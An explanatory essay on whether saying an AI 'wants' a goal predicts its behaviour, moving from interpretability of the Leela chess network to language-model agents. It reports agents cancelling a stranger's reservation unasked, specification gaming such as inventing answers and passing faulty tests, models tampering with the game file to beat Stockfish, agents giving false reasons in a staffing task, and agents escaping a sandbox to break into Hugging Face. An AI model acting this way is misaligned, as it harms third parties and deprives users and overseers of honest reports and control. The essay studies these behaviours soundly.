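Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested directly whether a chess network looks ahead. They ran a network from Leela Chess Zero without the usual search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it turns a position into a probability for every legal move in a single pass. It still reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess. The network keeps separate activations, or internal values, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for information about a future move in the activations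 for the square where that move would end.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles selected from 900,000 on Lichess. The selection leaves out puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because quick rules of thumb might be enough for them, and puzzles that the full network got wrong. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third if each side's turn counts as one move. If the network chooses the sacrifice because of the mate, its choice should depend on information stored at h4.

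In one experiment, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, which means copying internal values from one run of the network into another. They made a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, but replaced the values for one square with those from the altered puzzle. Replacing the values at layer 10 for the square where the third move ends reduced the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which would cut a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. They also looked for the most influential square in each puzzle apart from this one, the altered square and the square where the first move ends. Its average effect was 0.55, which would cut 50 percent to 37 percent.

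Jenner and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between squares. One head often passes information from the square where the third move ends to the square where the first move ends. The strength of that connection is one number out of about 1.5 million. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero reduced the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Other heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, blocking the information that the relevant piece's heads pass on from the third move's square changed the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases.

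Finally, a probe identified the third move's destination square with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe was 15 percent accurate on an untrained copy of the network.

These experiments make it hard to explain Leela's success on the puzzles only by how the current position looks. But Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network searches, because they studied only one line of play in each puzzle. They also chose difficult tactical positions that Leela solved, so the results may not apply to quiet ones. They found no comparable effect for the square of the opponent's reply, although minimax depends on that reply. They suggest this may be because the reply was usually obvious.

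*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the same network further. Probes could still find some information about the seventh move, though much less than about the third. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles for studying positions with two roughly equally good lines. Disrupting information about the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other. This suggests that the network weighs at least two lines, a possibility Jenner and colleagues hadn't tested. Cruz adds that the experiments can't show whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

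### When the network finds the move and plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's look-ahead can work while the network still chooses the wrong move. They worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. In a tournament between these shortened versions, the one that stopped a third of the way through was rated 908, the one that stopped two-thirds of the way through was rated 1055, and the full network was rated 2268.

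Later layers usually improve the network's play, but Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles in which an earlier layer favored the right move and the final output didn't. Almost half of the solutions ended in checkmate. When the researchers repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles, information about the third move still affected how strongly the network favored the right first move. A probe could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solved.

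About 87 percent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead. The network has a separate output that estimates the result of the game. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was better after the right move than after the one the network chose.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves. To test this, they shifted the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The modified network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved. The shift may do more than recover answers that earlier layers had found, because the modified network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before.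 Puzzles contain many sacrifices, so a network that sacrifices more readily will solve more of them.

The training target favored the right moves in these positions, so it doesn't explain the preference for safety. Leela's network learns to match how often a search tries each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of its visits went to the right move. The full engine, which combines the network with search, also finds the forgotten moves if it has enough time.

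Someone who knew only that the network looks ahead would have wrongly predicted the sacrifice. A better description of the network on its own is "it wants to win, looks a few plies ahead and tends to avoid sacrifices". The part about sacrifices becomes less useful as the engine gets more time to search. The experiments that changed the activations used only one network, so another version of Leela may need a different description.

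### What the mechanism adds to a good prediction

If a goal description already predicts well, knowing the mechanism helps most when conditions change. Suppose we have a search program, a list of its moves in every position that can arise in standard chess, and a neural network that chooses each move in one pass. "It wants to win" may predict all three equally well in ordinary games. In Chess960, the search program should keep most of its strength, because it can still work out where its moves lead. The list will have no entry for most of the new opening positions. The network may play much worse, as the one trained by Ruoss and colleagues did. Ordinary games alone would give us no reason to expect these differences.

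The mechanism can also help us choose between descriptions that predict the same moves. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, "it wants to win and sees the mate" and "it likes to put knights near the enemy king" both predict Ng6. But if the second were the whole explanation, disrupting the information stored at h4 should make little difference. Jenner and colleagues found large effects at such squares, which favours the first.

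Another description is harder to test against "it wants to win". The network's training rewarded it for matching a search, so a rival explanation is "it wants to play what the search would play". In the forgotten puzzles, the search nearly always prefers the winning move, so both descriptions wrongly predict that the network will play it. Evidence that the network looks ahead doesn't favor either description, since looking ahead would serve both goals. A tester would need to find positions where the search prefers a losing move and check which description predicts the network's choice.

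### "Computers Don't Want"

Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, objects to saying that computers want anything. His post *Computers Don't Want* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Fortnow thinks of computing as a Turing machine, a device that follows simple instructions as it reads input, uses memory and produces output. Such a machine has no wants, though its behaviour may be too complex for us to understand. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can tell us, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. But Fortnow warns against taking our lack of understanding as evidence of desires. If an AI system seems to pursue a goal, he writes that treating it as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism", and he regards the apparent goal as a property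 of the system's training.

One reader of Computational Complexity replied that following instructions at a low level could count as agency at a higher level. Another asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, a system made of parts that follow simple rules could still have desires.

A third reader mentioned the intentional stance and suggested that Rice's theorem makes lower-level prediction infeasible. But anyone can predict what an ordinary chess program will do by running a copy of it. The theorem only rules out a prediction method that works for every program.

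A better reply for search-based systems is that the goal description refers to parts of the mechanism. A programmer who says that a chess program wants to win can point to the scores for a win, a draw and a loss, and to the procedure that uses them to choose a move. If the programmer swaps the scores for winning and losing, the program will start trying to lose, as the description predicts. Training explains how a system came to behave this way, just as evolution helps explain why a mouse looks for food, but neither explanation rules out a goal.

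Fortnow's warning has more force when nobody has checked the mechanism. If the program brings its queen out early because of a fixed mobility score, it has no opinion about queens to revise, and it will play Qh5 again in the next game even after losing its queen a few times. Someone who took the remark about the early queen literally might expect the program to change its mind after those losses.

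## Applying the test to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes text, and software carries out some of it as actions. People say such an agent "wants to complete its task", much as they say a chess program wants to win. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent did so by cancelling another member's reservation, which the man hadn't asked for and the agent couldn't reverse. "It wants to complete its task" fits the cancellation, but it would have fitted an email to the gym just as well.

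### Options, instructions and scores

A chess program has a few dozen legal moves, while a language-model agent can write any text at all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, specifying a 20-token reply takes about 312 bits. Predicting only that the agent will write English saves a large share of those bits without referring to a goal, so beating chance is very weak evidence for a goal-based explanation. Before the run, the predictor has to sort the possible actions into a few categories, including "anything else", and give each a probability. The man on the waiting list might have listed asking the gym, booking another class and giving up, and the cancellation would have fallen under "anything else".

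In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings that sort actions in this way. Specification gaming means getting a high score through an action the developers or users didn't intend. On ordinary tasks, "it wants to do what the user intended" and "it wants the highest score" predict the same behaviour. The table shows four of the settings in which their predictions differ.

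| Setting | "It wants to do what the user intended" | "It wants the highest score" |
|---|---|---|
| One task file is empty, and a program checks only the format of the answers | Reports the gap | Invents an answer |
| The agent's valid sales fall short of its quota | Misses the quota | Records an invalid sale |
| An angry customer should get a link for rating the agent | Sends the link | Leaves the link out |
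| One test of the agent's code expects a wrong result | Submits no code that passes it | Writes code that passes it |

Every leading model the researchers tested gamed the score at least sometimes in most of the settings, so neither description fits all of the behaviour. Grok 4 did it most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which rewards a model for answers that score well. In every pair, the later model gamed its score more often, with increases of between 32 and 170 percent. On average, the rate rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and by 43 percent in the others.

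In the customer setting, Nishimura-Gasparian et al. could not tell from a single omission whether the agent left the link out on purpose, since it may have forgotten. They therefore ran the same agent with a friendly customer and counted only the difference between the two omission rates. This is a good control, but they set negative differences to zero, so an agent that forgot the link at random would still get a slightly positive score on average.

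The other novelty is that an agent's goal usually comes in its prompt, so a tester can change the goal by editing a sentence, without touching the program. But this also makes "it follows its instructions" a serious rival to "it wants to complete its task", and the two explanations predict different behaviour only where the instructions don't specify what to do. In the experiment by Taraz and colleagues, personal agents had to assign four employees to two projects, with only a broad instruction to handle the assignment. Two of the agents could learn from private messages that their employees refused to work with a certain colleague. Out of 140 such agents running on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid the pairing, though nobody had told them to. Someone predicting their behaviour from the prompt alone would have missed the goal that explained most of it.

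### Unable or unwilling

Some of the models that hadn't had reasoning training made too little progress on the harder tasks to game them, so we can't infer from those tasks what they would have done with more skill. Ordinary failures are ambiguous in the same way, because an agent that does a task badly may lack the ability to do it well or may not be using the ability it has. MEG gives a low score in both cases.

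Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind and his co-authors separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* by measuring the abilities first. If R is the agent's result, π its policy, π₀ a policy that acts at random and Π_c the set of policies with the same relevant abilities as the agent, its goal-directedness is

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max over π_c in Π_c of E[R_π_c] − E[R_π₀]).

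In their simplest task, the agent gets three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It doesn't know the heights, but it can measure a block as often as it likes. Each reading has random noise of about a tenth of the block's height. For a 9 cm block, one reading is typically off by 0.9 cm and the average of nine readings by 0.3 cm.

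The researchers test how well the agent can measure by giving it a separate task in which it only has to state the height of one block. They record its errors, then simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size on every block and stacks the two that seem tallest. The simulated agent's average result over 10,000 simulations is the result they would expect from the real agent if it fully used its ability to measure.

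Suppose there are four blocks. Two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. If the simulated agent averages 16.8 cm and the real one 16.2 cm, then GD is 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67. Another agent, which measures badly even when measuring is its only task, might also average 16.2 cm. If its simulated result were also 16.2 cm, its GD would be 1.

The other three tasks need more abilities.

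| Task | What the agent has to do | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the highest two-block tower from blocks of unknown height | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible, and state the answer | Listing the divisions, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Build those towers, while the environment randomly changes 20 percent of actions and often adds irrelevant text | The same, and building a given pair of towers |
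| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times for every combination of task and number of blocks. No model clearly reached a GD of 1 on the first or last task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close and may have. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then went ahead without them, building towers that were not the best possible.

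Goal-directedness (GD) did not always match performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD because they built towers about as well in this long task as they did when building towers was the whole task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers alone but did no better than the others in the long task, so their GD was lower.

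A long conversation can by itself make a language model less accurate. To check for this, the researchers led three Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so conversation length didn't fully explain their weaker results on the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below the level its measuring ability allowed.

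The shortfall may have causes other than indifference. An agent might not see how the subtasks fit together, although judging by the logs, the models nearly always did. Its developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short and finish quickly, in which case it is trading accuracy against another goal. GD covers only the goal in the prompt. It is useful for prediction because the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar on a test of whether an agent would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. An agent's GD on one of these tasks can therefore be used to make a rough forecast for another, at least with blocks.

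### A model's picture of the grid

An agent can also fail because it is wrong about its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for such errors inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model was given a text map of a square grid with walls and asked to move to a goal square one step at a time. It ran ten times on each of 300 grids, which had sides of 7 to 15 squares and ranged from having no inner walls to being full mazes.

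The agent could see the whole grid. In an earlier version, which hid distant squares, both this agent and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking walked back and forth and entered known dead ends. A tester who used only that version could easily have mistaken a lack of skill for a lack of interest in the goal.

When the agent had the full map, 97.3 percent of its moves lay on a shortest path in the smallest grids and 78.7 percent in the largest. The figure was 100 percent in grids without inner walls and 66.6 percent in full mazes. The researchers then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, and found no statistically significant difference. A simple habit such as preferring to go right would have done worse on many of the altered grids, so the result favours explaining the agent's moves by a goal rather than by a habit of that kind.

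The agent also sometimes picked up a key it did not need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, it still picked up the now useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went towards the key. About half of all moves on an open grid reduce the distance to any given square, so the key attracted the agent less than the 75 percent suggests. In grids with two equally short paths and a useless key on one, the agent picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time. Its success rate was 71.4 percent, compared with 75.5 percent in matching grids without a key.

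The agent ignored the useless key in most runs with a single path, so "it wants keys" would describe it poorly. But "it wants to reach the goal" needs an exception for keys. The researchers suspect that the exception comes from training text about games, in which keys usually help.

To learn how the agent represented the grid, the researchers trained probes on the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The probes classified each square as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The better kind of probe was right about 70 percent of the time. It usually located the agent and the goal to within two squares, but it often marked several neighbouring squares as well, and it located the walls poorly.

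The researchers then checked whether the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map were accurate. On average, 57.9 percent would have been, and they take this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence is suggestive, but a wrong map can make a wrong move look right by chance. In open grids, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so even an unrelated map would make many mistakes look right. The decoded maps also matched 82.5 percent of the agent's moves overall, slightly less than the real grids did. The match improved when the researchers allowed three, five or ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, but each extra position also lets more moves count as correct, which makes the description harder to refute.

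A second probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 66.5 percent of the time after the model had finished reasoning, up from 41.5 percent before. But it was better at predicting the first five moves before the reasoning, when it got all five right 7.3 percent of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1 percent of the time, though assuming that the agent keeps going in the same direction would also beat random guessing.

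Probes show what information is present. To test whether the model used it, the researchers used activation patching, replacing activations with those from runs in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching a single layer at the probed positions did not change the agent's choice. The choice changed only when they patched all layers at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it wrote its move. In the chess network Leela, patching one square in one layer had large effects, so the case for a matching mechanism is weaker here than for Leela.

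### A language model plays Stockfish

Early in 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI agents, told several language models to win a game against Stockfish. Some tampered with the game. An ordinary engine that "wants to win" cannot do this, because its search covers only legal moves. The language models could type commands as well as chess moves, which made tampering possible.

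OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of games and DeepSeek R1 in 11 percent, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025). Slashdot's *When AI Thinks It Will Lose, It Sometimes Cheats, Study Finds* adds that o1-preview succeeded 6 percent of the time. A later version of the study put the rate at 74 percent for OpenAI's o3 and 8 percent for DeepSeek, as Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons from a Chimp*.

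We can score two goal descriptions against these rates. From "It wants to win by any means", we predict tampering with 90 percent confidence, since honest play against Stockfish is hopeless. From "It wants to win by legal play", we predict no tampering with the same confidence. The table gives the average log loss of each description in bits per game. Giving tampering a 50 percent chance in every game would result in a loss of 1 bit per game.

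| Model | Games with tampering | "By any means" | "By legal play" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 11% | 2.97 | 0.50 |
| o1-preview | 37% | 2.15 | 1.32 |
| o3 | 74% | 0.98 | 2.50 |

Both descriptions predict o1-preview's behavior less well than a coin flip. A forecaster who knew only the 37 percent tampering rate would lose 0.95 bits per game, hardly better than the coin's 1 bit. To do better, a description has to predict which games the model will tamper in. One candidate is that the model tampers once it is losing. In one game, o1-preview was in a losing position when it wrote that it needed a completely different approach, and it then altered the file that stored the position.

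In its notes from that game, the model also wrote that its task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", which reads like a literal interpretation of the instruction. "It does what the prompt literally asks" and "it wants to win by any means" both fit Palisade's games, but they would predict different behavior if the prompt asked for a win by legal moves only. In Nishimura-Gasparian's eight settings, explicit bans on particular tricks greatly reduced specification gaming without ending it. If the same happened in chess, the literal description would correctly predict most runs but not all of them.

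*Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tampered only when the researchers prompted them to. They evidently could try, but that doesn't show they had been holding back out of respect for the rules, because the prompt may have given them an idea they wouldn't otherwise have produced.

The rates also depend on what counts as tampering. Summerfield and colleagues accept the figure for o3, which covers attempts to rewrite the position, but they object that the study also counted unexpected moves as tampering. The study included these moves because the model might be trying to confuse the engine, but weak players also make unexpected moves all the time.

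### The dispute over mental terms

That objection is part of a wider criticism by Summerfield and his co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute. They compare research on scheming AI, meaning AI that secretly pursues goals its developers don't share, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers reported impressive phrases but rarely asked how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking repeatedly for an orange, which could be explained as well by a simple rule of signing until the food comes as by grammar.

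They say researchers in the AI studies too often treat any departure from perfect behaviour as a sign of a hidden goal, though random variation would also produce departures. They suggest changing the story while keeping its structure. For example, if a model wavers between an instruction to finish some problems and an instruction to shut down, a tester could check whether it wavers as much between recommending one dessert and mentioning that another is better. They also compare a language model to an actor, because seeing someone play a gangster doesn't help us predict what that person will do after the play.

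Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a deception detector requires examples that are certainly deceptive, and that labelling them requires knowing what the model believes and is trying to achieve. They think behaviour may not be enough to determine this, even in principle. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs to go out, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Seeing what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical would help to decide between these explanations.

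They give two more alternatives. The first is that a model may treat a dramatic prompt as fiction. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it was a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and was questioned by the President, it answered with stage directions about its own posture. The second is that the prompt may change what the model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to this so firmly that they think it is wrong to call its answers lies. Each alternative could apply to the chess games, and each predicts different behavior. A model that treats the match as a story should tamper less once the prompt makes clear that a real person will rely on the result. A model with a learned reflex to look for shortcuts should also look for them in games it is winning.

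Taraz and colleagues know these criticisms and use mental terms anyway. They argue that attributing a goal to an agent after watching half of a run lets us forecast the other half far better than we otherwise could. They say this usually held in their experiments, and they make no claim about what goes on in the agent's mind. In the staffing experiment, 107 of the 135 agents that tried to avoid the colleague gave false or misleading reasons for doing so. Someone who had worked out the goal by the middle of a run could have expected the agent's next reason, whatever it was, to favour the other project too.

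This is the right kind of defence, but it includes no score, and "far better than without it" doesn't specify the alternative. The simple rule "the agent will repeat its last request" would also predict much of a deadlocked negotiation, and most of these runs ended without a valid assignment. A fair test would stop each run halfway and have two forecasters predict the rest, one using the goal and the other using the best simple rule. The forecaster using the goal should do better when something changes, for example when the other agent gives way or the chair asks why the first reason no longer applies.

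The two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Summerfield and colleagues accept that mental terms can be part of a reasonable description, and their co-author Mario Giulianelli later led the gridworld study. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish "as-if" descriptions of goals from claims that a system really has intentions, and hold that each claim needs its own evidence. "It wants to complete its task" can pass as an as-if description if it explains the agent's behavior better than the rules do. Under the definition Summerfield and colleagues use, calling an agent deceptive also requires showing that it represented the truth while asserting something else.

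### Forecasting something new

People most want forecasts of actions that an agent has never taken. Soares has argued that the ability to carry out long tasks goes together with wanting, in the behavioural sense that he and Yudkowsky use. Long tasks run into obstacles that nobody foresaw. If a task has ten points at which any of five things can go wrong, there are almost ten million combinations, too many for a stored list of responses. A system that regularly finishes such tasks must keep finding new ways to reach the same end, which is what he means by wanting.

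Much of this is true by definition. But the claim that no collection of simpler habits would be enough could be false, and a tester can check it by measuring how much better the goal predicts behavior than the best rule does, on both short and long tasks. If Soares is right, the goal's lead should grow with the length of the task. The block-stacking models used their measuring ability less fully in larger tasks, but this is weak evidence against his claim, which is about systems that succeed, because those agents often failed to build the best towers.

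A harder problem, raised in a comment under "Grokking the Intentional Stance", is that a description can have predicted a system well so far without explaining why the system would later act in a new way. Suppose an agent has finished a thousand tasks using only the accounts it had permission to use. Both "it wants to complete its task" and "it wants to complete its task with the accounts it is allowed to use" fit this record. The two descriptions predict different behavior only once the agent gets a task it can't finish with those accounts, and the record contains no such task.

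Soares's argument gives some reason to expect a new method there, but it doesn't tell us which methods the agent would refuse to use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026 had already escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Yet Taraz and colleagues point out that the agents declined to email a real person, and that one agent noted the contact would probably be unwelcome. If we had said that the agents pursue their goal "by any means", we would have wrongly expected them to send the email, and if we had said "by permitted means", we would have wrongly expected them to stay in the sandbox. Taraz and colleagues suggest that agents apply different standards to computers and to people, which researchers could now test on new cases.

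For a chess program, reading the code can fill such a gap, as it did for the added move that removes the opponent's queen. Nobody can yet work out a language model's choices that way. Anyone who needs to know whether an agent would cancel a stranger's reservation should run the agent many times in a dummy booking system where cancelling is the only way to get the place, before giving it access to a real one.
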